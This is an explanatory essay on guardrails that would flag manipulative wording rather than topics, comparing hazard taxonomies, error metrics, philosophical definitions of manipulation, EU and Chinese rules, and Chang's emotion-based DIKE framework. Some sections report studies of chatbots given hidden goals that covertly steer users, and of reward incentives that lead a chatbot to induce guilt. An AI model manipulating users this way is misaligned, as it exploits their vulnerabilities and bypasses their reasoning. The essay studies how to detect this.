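# Guardrails that judge manipulative behaviour in text, not only its topic

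## How text guardrails work and what a topic filter misses

A text guardrail is a filter that checks text and then passes, flags, blocks or changes it. Companies use guardrails on their chatbots, and social platforms use similar filters on users' posts. Most of these filters sort text by its literal content, meaning the claims it states and its topic, such as weapons, drugs, self-harm or fraud. A smaller body of work, much of it from 2025 and 2026, concerns filters that would judge linguistic behaviour, which is how a message affects its reader through wording, emphasis and emotion. A message can press, soothe or shame someone into a decision without mentioning a forbidden topic. Chang (2025) makes the fullest proposal for such a filter in *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment*, which maps emotions to linguistic behaviours.

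A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes by predicting one token at a time. A classifier is a program that takes in a text and returns a label, such as "unsafe", or a score, such as 0.93. Most guardrails are built around a classifier, which is now often a language model itself.

### From text to score to action

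A guardrail can check what the user typed before the model receives it, or check the model's reply before the user sees it. A platform may have no language model to guard, in which case the filter checks the posts that people write for one another.

In *Llama Guard*, the paper behind Meta's original guardrail model, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that checking a prompt and checking a reply are separate tasks. In their example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the reply recommends stealing one from a zoo. They considered reusing platforms' existing moderation tools but found them inadequate, partly because the tools didn't distinguish between prompts and replies and partly because each tool enforced one fixed policy.

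IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes how the filters in its watsonx.ai service work. A classifier splits the text into sentences and scores each one for how likely it is to contain hate speech, abuse or profanity. An administrator sets a threshold between 0 and 1, and any score that reaches it triggers the filter. If the flagged text came from the user, the filter blocks it from reaching the model and shows the user a rejection notice. If it came from the model, the filter replaces it with a notice that harmful text was removed. A threshold of 0.1 or 0.2 catches more harmful text but also flags harmless text. A threshold of 0.8 or 0.9 raises fewer false alarms but lets more harmful text through, and a threshold of 1 turns the filter off.

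Llama Guard is a language model that responds with "safe" or "unsafe", followed in the "unsafe" case by the categories that the text violates. To get a score, Inan and colleagues use the probability that the model assigns to the first token of its output. Microsoft's catalogue page for a later version, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes the same method and adds a threshold for the score.

Those categories come from a hazard list. Inan and colleagues say that before building any guardrail, a developer needs a taxonomy of risks, which become the classifier's classes, and guidelines that separate acceptable from unacceptable text within each risk. Because the list largely determines what a guardrail detects, reading it is a good way to find out what the guardrail is for.

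### One loan, offered three ways

An invented example makes the lists easier to test. A lawful lender writes to a possible customer, and the letter exists in three versions.

- Version A: "We can lend you $2,000, to repay in one sum after twelve months, at 9 per cent interest. Our fee is $150. The offer closes on Friday."
- Version B: "We can lend you $2,000, to repay in one sum after twelve months, at 9 per cent interest. Our fee is $150. The offer closes on Friday. Hurry, time is running out! If you cared about your family you would sign tonight."
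- Version C: "We can lend you $2,000, to repay in one sum after twelve months, at 9 per cent interest. The offer closes on Friday."

The loan costs $330, made up of $180 in interest and a $150 fee. A reader of version A can work that out. Version B includes the same figures, but it also gives the reader a reason to feel ashamed of stopping to add them up and pressures them to sign tonight, although the offer stays open until Friday. Version C is calm and every sentence in it is true, but its reader will think the loan costs $180.

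All three letters have the same topic, a consumer loan. What is wrong with version B is there on the page, in the last two sentences. What is wrong with version C is not on the page at all, and a filter that scores one sentence at a time, as IBM's does, has no sentence to score. Only someone who already knows about the fee could spot the gap. (Whether B and C are both manipulation, or only B, depends on the definition one picks.)

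### What the published hazard lists cover

The original Llama Guard list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. None of them fits a loan offer. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists fourteen default categories for the later Llama Guard 4, none of which is manipulation. The nearest are non-violent crimes, whose examples include fraud and scams, and specialized advice, which covers any specialized financial, medical or legal advice. A lawful lender's offer is not a scam, and if quoting the terms of a loan counts as specialized financial advice, that category applies equally to all three versions of the offer.

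The industry consortium MLCommons publishes a list with wider influence. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that tests chatbots with prompts in twelve hazard categories, from violent crimes to defamation. Filters have followed its taxonomy too, and Microsoft describes Llama Guard 3 as aligned to the MLCommons hazards. The taxonomy has no category for manipulation. It lists "psychological abuse" and "intimidation" as examples of nonviolent crimes, but this may not cover version B, because the rule forbids replies that enable, encourage or endorse such crimes. A chatbot that coaches a user in bullying his sister breaks this rule. It is much less clear that a chatbot breaks it by pressuring the user himself, at least when the pressure falls short of a crime.

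AILuminate's rule on financial advice applies more directly to the loan, but it's an odd fit. A reply that gives financial advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional, and fails if it doesn't. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators not to judge whether the advice is accurate, so the missing fee in version C can't count against it. If an annotator decided that "sign tonight" turned version B into advice, adding a line that recommends a qualified adviser would let it pass under this rule, even with its appeal to guilt unchanged. Subtle pressure is also harder to catch because annotators lean towards "benign" when a text is truly ambiguous, and because the benchmark looks at a single prompt and reply, which means it can't detect pressure that builds up over a long conversation. The benchmark's developers acknowledge this last limit and leave longer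 conversations to future versions.

Among the fixed lists here, only NVIDIA's has an entry for manipulation. For *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) collected 34,248 samples of text from exchanges between people and language models, and had annotators label most of them against twelve core categories. When none fitted, annotators could choose "Other" and describe the hazard in their own words. The researchers later sorted these descriptions into nine further categories, including "Manipulation". The annotators had therefore found what they saw as manipulation in text that the twelve core categories did not cover.

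It is hard to say what the researchers meant by "manipulation". They tried giving their guardrail model the list of categories in several forms. Manipulation is item 15 in the longest list of names, with no explanation, and it is missing from the version that spells out what each category forbids and permits. The closest thing to a definition is under "Threat", where the guidelines mention intimidation as a tactic for coercion or control. The annotators had instructions to consider tone and the writer's intent as well as individual words, so the labels may well reflect more than topic. But nobody outside the project can tell from the word alone whether version B counts as manipulation, let alone version C.

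A finding from the same paper suggests why the missing definition might matter more for manipulation than for other categories. Ghosh and colleagues found that giving the model full descriptions did not consistently beat giving it bare category names. They suspect that the underlying language model already knows enough to understand a hazard "from its topic". That is plausible for malware or firearms, but manipulation isn't tied to a topic and can appear in a loan offer, a love letter or a charity appeal. The finding also rests on scores for the overall decision between safe and unsafe, and the researchers describe the nine added categories as sparse, so it is weak evidence that the model can recognise manipulation without a definition.

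Some classifiers don't rely on a fixed list. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable classifiers that take a text and a policy the developer has written, and return a verdict with their reasoning. They check for manipulation if the policy covers it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy include instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating from acceptable text, and short examples close to the boundary. A developer could use the loan letters as examples.

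Even OpenAI's own sample policies are organised by topic. Its pack for protecting teenagers has six policies, on subjects such as graphic violence and age-restricted goods. The one on dangerous activities flags "social pressure", with the example "Everyone at school is doing it, don't be the only one who's scared." This usefully targets linguistic behaviour, but only when the pressure is to do something dangerous. The policy would not cover the same sentence about taking out a loan. A developer who wanted to cover it would have to write a definition of manipulation, which the other lists also lack.

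The comparison so far covers written rules, but a trained classifier can behave differently from the rules behind it. OpenAI explains that a traditional classifier never receives the policy and instead learns a boundary from thousands of labelled examples. If many of the scams in its training data also contained panic and guilt, it might well score version B above version A. It would be right to flag version B but wrong to label it fraud, because the offer is lawful, and it would still let version C through.

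To tell the three letters apart for the right reasons, a filter needs a definition of manipulation. Its builders then have to show that people or software can detect manipulation in text with some reliability. Someone also has to decide what happens to a flagged message, since blocking version B would remove the true figures it contains.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A few terms describe how reliable a filter is. Suppose people have sorted 1,000 loan letters by hand and found 100 that apply pressure the way version B does. A filter flags 120 letters, including 80 of those 100.

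The other 40 flagged letters are false positives, which means they are harmless. One might be a copy of version A, flagged because "closes on Friday" resembled false urgency. Precision is the share of flagged letters that are pressing, here 80 out of 120, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of pressing letters that the filter caught, 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision.

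Precision also depends on how rare the target is. If only 10 letters in 1,000 applied pressure, and the filter made errors at the same rates, it would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 44 others, so its precision would drop to about 15 per cent. This is the more realistic case for a platform, since most ordinary messages are presumably not manipulative.

OpenAI handles the trade-off in some areas, such as biology and self-harm, with two stages. Small, fast classifiers with high recall flag anything that might be relevant, and a slower model then reviews the flagged text by reasoning from the written policy. The second stage uses a lot of computing. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16 per cent of the total. The second stage is also not always more accurate, as OpenAI has seen classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

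Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The first filter above has an F1 of 0.73. An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which categories were used to label the test prompts. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.79 on prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories and 0.38 on prompts labelled under NVIDIA's.

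Every one of these figures assumes that somebody has already sorted the letters correctly. The usual check is to have two judges label the same texts separately and see how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who both answer "safe" most of the time will agree a good deal by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

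Kappa, which corrects the agreement between judges for chance, is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. If two judges agree on 74 letters out of 100 and each labels half the letters manipulative, chance alone would give 50 per cent agreement, and kappa is 0.24 / 0.50, or 0.48. If each labels only a fifth of them manipulative, chance would give 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), and kappa falls to 0.06 / 0.32, or 0.19. The first pair share at least a rough idea of what they are looking for, while the second pair barely do, even though their raw agreement is the same.

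Ghosh and colleagues report roughly 74 per cent agreement among their annotators across the whole Aegis list. They give no kappa, and the calculations above don't apply to more than two categories and at least three annotators per sample, so the figure could reflect decent or rather poor agreement. It also doesn't measure agreement on the manipulation label alone. If kappa on that label were low, no threshold could fix the problem, because the filter would be trained on inconsistent judgements.

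## What counts as manipulation in a text

People need a shared idea of manipulation before they can agree on which letters are manipulative. Philosophers offer several accounts, and the four that matter most here define manipulation as influence that stays hidden, influence that puts someone in a faulty state of mind, influence that makes someone fall short of an ideal, or influence by a person who doesn't care whether it gives the other any reasons. The choice matters for a filter because version B of the loan letter, which most people would probably call the manipulative one, counts as manipulation on some of these accounts but not others.

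### Four accounts

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly", by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides (quoted in Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*). People who don't notice an influence can't consent to it and may fail to resist it, so they lose some control over their own choices.

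Much current work on AI treats manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing a chatbot's manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the user can't see. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls the hidden-influence view the most influential in the field but warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness. Covertness is a good proxy because more covertness means more manipulation on average, but relying on it backfires in some cases.

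Robert Noggle describes manipulation as trying to give someone a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or a similar fault. What counts as a fault depends on the manipulator's view, so if I try to make you afraid of something I think is dangerous, I'm not manipulating you, even if I'm wrong.

Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for such states, in ways that typically aren't in that person's self-interest. Her definition doesn't mention the influencer's intentions or opinion of those ideals, so a sincere person can manipulate. It has trouble with tricks that help their target, such as frightening a smoker into quitting with an invented statistic.

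Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless. They choose a method because it works and don't care whether it reveals to the other person any reasons to comply. On this account, influence can be manipulative even if it is completely open and leaves the person with true beliefs and fitting emotions. The usual worry is that this account covers too much. For example, a shop owner who plays pleasant music to keep customers inside has probably not considered whether the music reveals reasons to buy, and so would count as a manipulator.

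### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudging

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) draw on several of these philosophers for a working definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does, and manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the other person examines it. Version A of the loan letter comes close to rational persuasion because it gives the reader what she needs to work out the cost and leaves her to decide.

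Deception means deliberately causing false beliefs, and Akbulut and colleagues count it as a special case of manipulation. A letter that said "there is no fee" would be plainly deceptive. Version C can deceive without a false sentence, if the lender left out the fee to make the reader misjudge the cost. Version B gives the true figures and the true closing date, so a filter that only checked claims for accuracy might flag little more than "time is running out".

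Coercion restricts a person's choices. If the lender wrote "sign, or we will tell your employer about your debts", the reader could reason well and still sign, because the threat makes refusing worse.

Nudging changes how the options are arranged, for example by ticking the twelve-month loan in advance on an application form. Akbulut and colleagues keep nudging separate from manipulation, but the border is disputed. Carroll and colleagues mention that changing the default on organ donor forms might be called beneficial manipulation. Such a change affects registrations through inertia and the effort of switching from the default. This dispute may never matter for a text filter, since a ticked box isn't part of the wording.

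### The loan letters and four hard cases

Four more invented messages bring out the differences between the accounts.

- A fire warning: "Fire on the third floor. Leave by the east stairs now or you could die." There is a fire.
- An admitted guilt trip: "I'm going to guilt-trip you, and I won't pretend otherwise. After everything I've done for you, you owe me the use of your car."
- Sincere flattery: "You're the best writer on this team. Would you draft the report?" The sender believes the compliment, but included it because compliments get results.
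- A calm selection of true facts: "Three villages now have clean water from the wells we dug last year." The charity doesn't mention the seven other wells, which ran dry.

| Message | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Falling short of ideals (Barnhill) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, version A | No | No | No | No, if the lender means to inform |
| Loan, version B | Doubtful | Yes, if the lender thinks the guilt is misplaced | Yes, if the guilt is misplaced and signing is bad for her | Yes, if the lender chose guilt because it works |
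| Loan, version C | Yes, if the omission is deliberate | Yes, if the lender means to mislead | Yes, perhaps even if the omission is an accident | Yes, if the lender chose the facts for their effect |
| Fire warning | No | No | No | No, if the sender means to show the danger |
| Admitted guilt trip | No | Yes, if the sender thinks no such debt exists | Yes, if no such debt exists and lending is bad for the reader | Yes, if the sender chose guilt because it works |
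| Sincere flattery | Depends on what the reader notices | No | Yes, if the praise is inflated and it costs the reader | Yes |
| Calm selection | Yes, if the omission is deliberate | Yes, if the charity means to mislead | Yes, if donors are misled to their cost | Yes, if the charity chose the facts for their effect |

The hidden-influence account doesn't fit version B easily, because the reader knows that the lender wants to sell her a loan and can see the sentence about her family. A defender of the account could reply that she doesn't notice how guilt affects her judgement, which may be true of some readers. But then whether the letter is manipulative depends on how alert its reader is, and a filter has no information about that. Version C is a much clearer case on this account if the lender left out the fee on purpose, although it's harder to catch than version B.

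The fire warning is not manipulation under any of the four accounts, at least when the sender means to show people the danger. It would be under a cruder rule that counted anything that cuts short calm reflection. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a definition by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which combines bypassed deliberation with other signs of harm. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition might wrongly cover a story that plays on emotions. The fear the warning causes is appropriate because there is a fire. If the third floor were safe, the same two sentences would be a cruel trick, and a filter couldn't tell the two cases apart from the text.

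An admitted guilt trip is a standard objection to defining manipulation by covertness. It hides neither its goal nor its method, yet it can still work, because knowing that someone is trying to make you feel guilty doesn't always stop the guilt. According to Carroll and colleagues, Noggle lists three common ways to characterise manipulation: trickery, pressure and the bypassing of reason. Pressure fits this case well. One could also call an open guilt trip just an unpleasant request. That seems right if the reader owes the sender a favour, since the guilt then reflects a real reason to comply, but wrong if the sender made up the debt.

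Noggle and Klenk disagree about flattery. On Noggle's account, the sender isn't manipulating, because she believes what she is saying and isn't trying to create a fault in the reader. On Klenk's, she is, because she would have paid the compliment whether or not it was a reason to take on the work. On Barnhill's account, even sincere praise can be manipulation if the reader is actually a mediocre writer and spends a miserable weekend on the report. I doubt any annotator could settle this from the two sentences alone, and different annotators would probably make different assumptions about the sender.

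The charity's message is difficult to judge because every message leaves something out. An honest fundraiser might omit the dry wells because she thinks the money has since paid for their repair. Akbulut and colleagues even gave the comparison group in their experiments a set of information cards that favoured one side. On most of the accounts, a selection is manipulative because of the purpose behind it, or because of how far it leaves readers from the truth on something that matters to them.

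### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

The accounts above were developed to describe manipulation by people, and two of them depend on what the manipulator believes or cares about. Carroll and colleagues look for versions of these ideas that could apply to an AI system. They describe four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation vary, but don't settle on a single definition.

An **incentive** exists when influencing people would increase the reward a system receives in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, a graph that links the system's actions, the things they affect and the reward. If a path from action to reward runs through a person's state, the system has an incentive to control that state. Suppose a lender trains a chatbot to maximise signed loans. One path runs from the chatbot's message to the customer's guilt, then to the signature,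 then to the reward. The chatbot therefore has an incentive to make customers feel guilty, although no one at the company asked for this.

A chatbot with an incentive to manipulate may still not do so, because it may have too little data or capacity to learn how. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. A system can pick up manipulative phrasing by imitating human writing, and a system with random settings could produce it by chance.

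**Intent** is meant to separate systematic behaviour from accidents. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They add that this makes no claim about the system's moral status and takes no responsibility away from its designers. The test is hard to apply. One proposal requires that the system had alternatives and that its action was at least as good as any of them according to its own model of the world, but researchers can't readily inspect that model in a language model. Another approach is to change how the system's actions affect people and check whether it adapts to keep its influence. Some philosophers require less than full intent. Marcia Baron argues that a human manipulator need only have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it.

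**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could measure it by asking people, but the question itself may prompt them to say they noticed something. Researchers could instead measure how poorly people understand the system. But even the designers of AI systems don't fully understand them, so nearly all AI influence might count as covert by this measure, which makes it a weak way to single out manipulation.

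Measuring **harm** requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If researchers compare people with their earlier state, they will count every change as damage, including what a reader learns from the news. Some researchers therefore estimate how people would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues also point out that some apparent manipulation isn't clearly harmful, so a definition that requires harm will miss manipulation that leaves its target better off.

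### Can a filter read manipulation off the page?

The case for judging text by behaviour and not only by topic can be set out as a short argument.

1. Manipulation lies in how a message influences its reader, not in what the message is about.
2. How a message influences its reader leaves traces in the wording.
3. A filter can read those traces.

If all three are true, a filter can detect manipulation by reading messages.

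The first premise is right about topics, since the three loan letters share one and none of the four accounts mentions topic. But "how a message influences its reader" covers several things, and one can be present without the others. Noggle and Klenk look mainly at the sender, while Barnhill looks at the reader's resulting state. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum look at both, requiring that the sender intend the influence and that the reader fail to notice it. So one can accept the premise and still think that much of what makes a message manipulative lies outside the message.

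The main problem with the second premise is that the same text can be manipulative from one sender and not from another. Two employees of the lender might send version B word for word. One sincerely believes that any loving parent would sign at once, while the other thinks the appeal to family is nonsense but knows that it sells loans. On Noggle's account, only the second employee is manipulating, but no filter can distinguish the letters because they are identical.

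When the sender is an AI, access to its private reasoning can help a judge identify manipulation. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 13 language models played an assistant in 1,000 scenarios, with another model as the human user. At each turn the assistant wrote out its reasoning and then a reply, and the simulated user received only the reply. The human and automated judges received both, because the reasoning "helps identify latent strategic intentions". Of the three manipulation strategies with the highest average scores, two belong to a group that the researchers describe in terms of concealed intentions and hidden goals. Judges who saw only the replies would presumably have found those two harder to score. A company could pass its chatbot's reasoning to a guardrail, but a platform that filters human posts has no comparable record to use. Even for a chatbot, the written reasoning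 may not match what produced the reply.

A chatbot's hidden goal can also be hard to detect from its text. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,035 people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice. Some of the chatbots had a hidden goal, either harmful, such as making the user dependent, or prosocial. In the paper's example, the harmful version tells a lonely user, "I can be the one place you come to", while the prosocial version gives support that preserves the user's independence. The wording hints at the goal in this case, but a recommendation for a paid meditation app can be word for word the same whether or not the app's maker paid for the recommendation.

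Shen and colleagues also report an earlier finding by Sabour and colleagues that chatbots given only a covert goal steered people towards harmful options nearly as well as those given explicit psychological strategies. This suggests that a chatbot can influence people without being told to use recognisable tactics. But a chatbot with a covert goal may well adopt such tactics unprompted, so the result doesn't show that the messages were free of them.

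Identifying manipulation can also require knowing the reader's weaknesses, which the text may not show. Under the hidden-influence account, a manipulator must target a vulnerability, and Shen and colleagues treat tailoring to an individual as especially troubling. Version B might amuse a reader with savings and panic one who missed last month's rent. Sometimes the tailoring is visible in the text, as when a chatbot mentions that a user is introverted. Often it isn't, and a filter would need to know what the sender knew about the recipient.

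The second premise is still useful in a weaker form. Some manipulation leaves traces in the text, mostly the kind that works through pressure and emotion, but omission, the method used in version C, does not. Chang's framework depends on at least this weaker premise.

As for the third premise, a filter has some advantages over a human target. Guilt and flattery shouldn't affect it the way they affect someone who is lonely or short of money. Its operator can also give it information that the reader lacks. With the lender's price list, a filter could detect that version C omits the $150 fee, and with the chatbot's instructions it could detect a hidden sales target. But comparing a text with other records is a different job from reading its wording, and takes more work. Without such records, the filter risks flagging the honest fire warning along with the false one. The argument therefore supports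 a filter that looks for pressure in a message and treats it as evidence of manipulation, but not one that gives a final verdict from the words alone.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm, which is useful because a filter usually has to act before anyone knows what a message will do. Process harm is the wrong done to a person by trying to bypass her reasoning, whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what she believes or does and the change is against her interests.

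Suppose version B goes to three people. Ana throws it away. Ben signs in a panic, but the loan replaces a much more expensive debt and leaves him better off. Carla signs in the same panic and pays $330 for a loan she didn't need. On this view, all three suffered process harm, but only Carla suffered outcome harm. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its process, so they hold that it always involves process harm. They call this harm "pro tanto", meaning that it counts against an act but can be outweighed by other considerations. Tricking a confused man into leaving a burning house would still involve this kind of harm, but almost everyone would find the trick acceptable.

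Shen and colleagues separate whether an influence is manipulation from whether it is wrong. They judge whether it is wrong by whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can undo the decision and how much power each side has. On this view, some manipulation can be acceptable all things considered, whereas a definition based on harmful outcomes would not count those cases as manipulation.

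Akbulut and colleagues recommend including process harm in tests of a model before release, because researchers can reliably observe the model's behaviour in advance. The same reasoning applies to a filter, which can estimate whether version B puts improper pressure on readers but can't predict whether its reader will be Ana, Ben or Carla. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the frequency of manipulative behaviour did not consistently predict outcomes, although they had hoped it might. A filter that catches a lot of process harm might therefore prevent less outcome harm than its operator expects.

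### What EU and Chinese law forbid

The European Union's AI Act makes its ban on manipulation depend on outcomes. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if further conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Interfering with someone's reasoning is therefore not enough to trigger the ban, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* takes the underlying goal to be protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions.

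If a chatbot wrote version B, the appeal to family might well count as a manipulative technique, but the harm is harder to judge. An unnecessary $330 is annoying for most households and probably not "significant", whereas the same loan could push a family already behind on rent into default. So whether identical sentences are lawful could depend on the reader's finances, which the filter has no data on. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measure smaller harms than the Act requires, partly because harm that is slight for each person may be large across a society.

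The word "purposefully" also brings back the problem of intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* suggests reading it without assuming a humanlike mind, by asking whether the system reasons or plans towards an objective, as Carroll and colleagues do. The Act's wording reduces the problem a little because it also covers techniques that distort behaviour without aiming to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) can help companies interpret such terms. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025, and a later version is dated 29 July 2025. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, described the draft as an aid to consistent enforcement that is neither binding nor authoritative. A developer can use the guidelines to write a filter's policy but can't treat them as a guarantee of compliance.

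Article 8 of China's Interim Measures for human-like AI interaction services bars providers from using "emotional manipulation or other means" to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their lawful interests, as translated in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Five government departments jointly issued the measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026).

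Translators differ slightly on the key term. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by the Chinese lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), gives it as 情感操纵, "emotional manipulation", in line with Latham & Watkins. City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), uses a phrase closer to "psychological manipulation". The Measures don't define the term, so a developer still has to choose among accounts like the four above.

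The rules came to depend more on outcomes as they were drafted. The public draft, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), banned inducing unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps", whether or not harm resulted. A separate clause banned emotional manipulation that damaged a user's dignity or mental health. The final Measures moved emotional manipulation into the clause on decisions, added a requirement of harm to the user's lawful interests, and dropped the explicit mention of misleading information from that clause. Version C would have fitted the draft's wording, but under the final text a regulator would have to treat it as one of the "other means".

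Even so, the Chinese condition looks easier to meet than the European one because it doesn't require significant harm, though its scope is much narrower. The Measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and similar tools that don't offer such interaction. They most likely wouldn't cover a lender's ordinary chatbot, but they would cover a companion chatbot that had comforted Carla for months and then urged her to "sign tonight". 段 and colleagues list improper steering of purchases and investment advice among the situations that the clause covers.

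Other parts of the Measures cover more than individual messages. Article 8 also bans pandering to users so heavily that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and Article 10 forbids providers from making psychological control a goal of the service. An inspector could look for such a goal in design documents or training targets, which are not available to a text filter.

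Latham & Watkins advise that compliance will in practice involve measures such as output filtering and content moderation. The filter must also cover the user's side of the conversation. Under Article 13, in City-Yuwa's translation, a provider that discovers clear signs that a user is facing or has suffered a serious financial loss must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

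## Measuring the emotional behaviour of a message

To detect pressure in a message, a filter has to measure something in the wording. Chang (2025), in *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework*, proposes measuring emotions. His filter estimates which emotions a text contains and in what proportions, then checks which kind of linguistic behaviour usually goes with that mixture. For instance, a letter heavy in fear and guilt might match a pressuring style, and a mostly calm one might match a plain style.

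### Three branches

The framework borrows from the separation of powers in government. A language model is the executive and produces text. DIKE, named after the Greek goddess of justice, is the legislature. It sets the guardrail and in practice also applies it, by classifying each text, comparing it with the rule and proposing changes. ERIS, named after the goddess of discord, is the judiciary and contests DIKE's decisions with arguments from other cultural perspectives.

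Chang criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making chatbots behave, in which people rate replies and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they rated highly. The ratings can carry the raters' biases, and a model can learn to earn high ratings without behaving well. RLHF also tends to fix one behaviour at a time, which Chang compares to telling someone to make the bed when the dishes also need washing. Each fix can also damage the model's existing abilities.

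DIKE avoids this last problem because it is separate from the language model and never changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. Llama Guard and other external filters avoid it for the same reason, so this is a reason to prefer a guardrail to more training, but it doesn't yet show that the guardrail should measure emotions.

The three branches may also be less independent than the comparison with government suggests, and could easily miss the same problems even though they have different jobs. *Integrating Emotional and Linguistic Models for Ethical Compliance in Large Language Models* (Chang, 2024), the first paper on the framework, describes ERIS as essentially a duplicate of DIKE with instructions to take the opposing side. DIKE learns from data generated by GPT-4, the kind of model DIKE is supposed to oversee.

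### The BEAM scale

DIKE builds on a scale of emotions called BEAM (Behavioral Emotion Analysis Model). BEAM starts from two older emotion wheels, by the psychologists Robert Plutchik and Klaus Scherer. Some emotions that face each other on the wheels aren't opposites in ordinary language (Plutchik pairs trust with disgust), and the wheels have no numbers for the steps between an emotion and its opposite. BEAM replaces them with seven straight lines, or spectra, each with positions at −1, −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The table leaves out the two mildest positions, −0.3 and 0.3.

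| −1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terror | Fear | Calm | Courage | Heroism |
| Grief | Sadness | Surprise | Joy | Ecstasy |
| Distrust | Wary | Acceptance | Trust | Admiration |
| Recklessness | Negligence | Cautiousness | Anticipation | Vigilance |
| Rage | Anger | Tolerance | Peace | Tranquility |
| Loathing | Disgust | Indifference | Delight | Enthusiasm |
| Distraction | Disinterest | Dullness | Fascination | Amazement |

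A program can use the numbers to treat emotions as quantities. Changing the sign gives the opposite emotion, so sadness at −0.6 becomes joy at 0.6. Moving the number towards zero makes the emotion milder, so anger at −0.6 becomes annoyance at −0.3.

Chang calls the values approximate and says that users can calibrate them. Some placements are still strange. Surprise sits halfway between grief and ecstasy, although it seems to be a different sort of thing from either. A positive score also doesn't mean that a text is good, because a text full of admiration for its reader scores 1 on the third line, and flattery would score the same.

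BEAM does not include guilt or shame. Chang gives three reasons in the 2024 paper: the two emotions usually follow a behaviour rather than cause it, their triggers differ a lot between cultures, and expressing them rarely breaks an ethical rule. These are fair points about a writer who feels guilty, but they don't cover one who makes somebody else feel guilty, as version B of the loan letter does. The 2025 paper leaves complex emotions to future work and calls their relevance to AI safety secondary, though they look rather central to a filter against manipulation.

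In practice DIKE also uses words that aren't on BEAM's scale. The experiment described below counted love, hope and melancholy, so adding guilt should be possible.

### From rewritten letters to emotion vectors

An administrator first chooses a behaviour spectrum, meaning an ordered series of ways to write. Chang's example for letters has seven levels: despair, longing, wishful, neutral, hopeful, contentment and joy. DIKE then goes through four steps.

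1. GPT-4 rewrites each of N documents at each of L levels, which gives N × L versions. Ten loan letters at seven levels would give 70.
2. GPT-4 reads every version and lists its M most prominent emotions.
3. For each level, DIKE counts how often each emotion turned up in the N versions. These counts make up the level's emotion vector, a list with one number per emotion.
4. When a new text arrives, DIKE works out its emotion vector and measures how similar it is to each of the L reference vectors. It assigns the text to the closest level.

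Chang calls this self-supervised learning because the program makes its own labelled examples. GPT-4 wrote the letter to be despairing, so nobody has to read it and label it.

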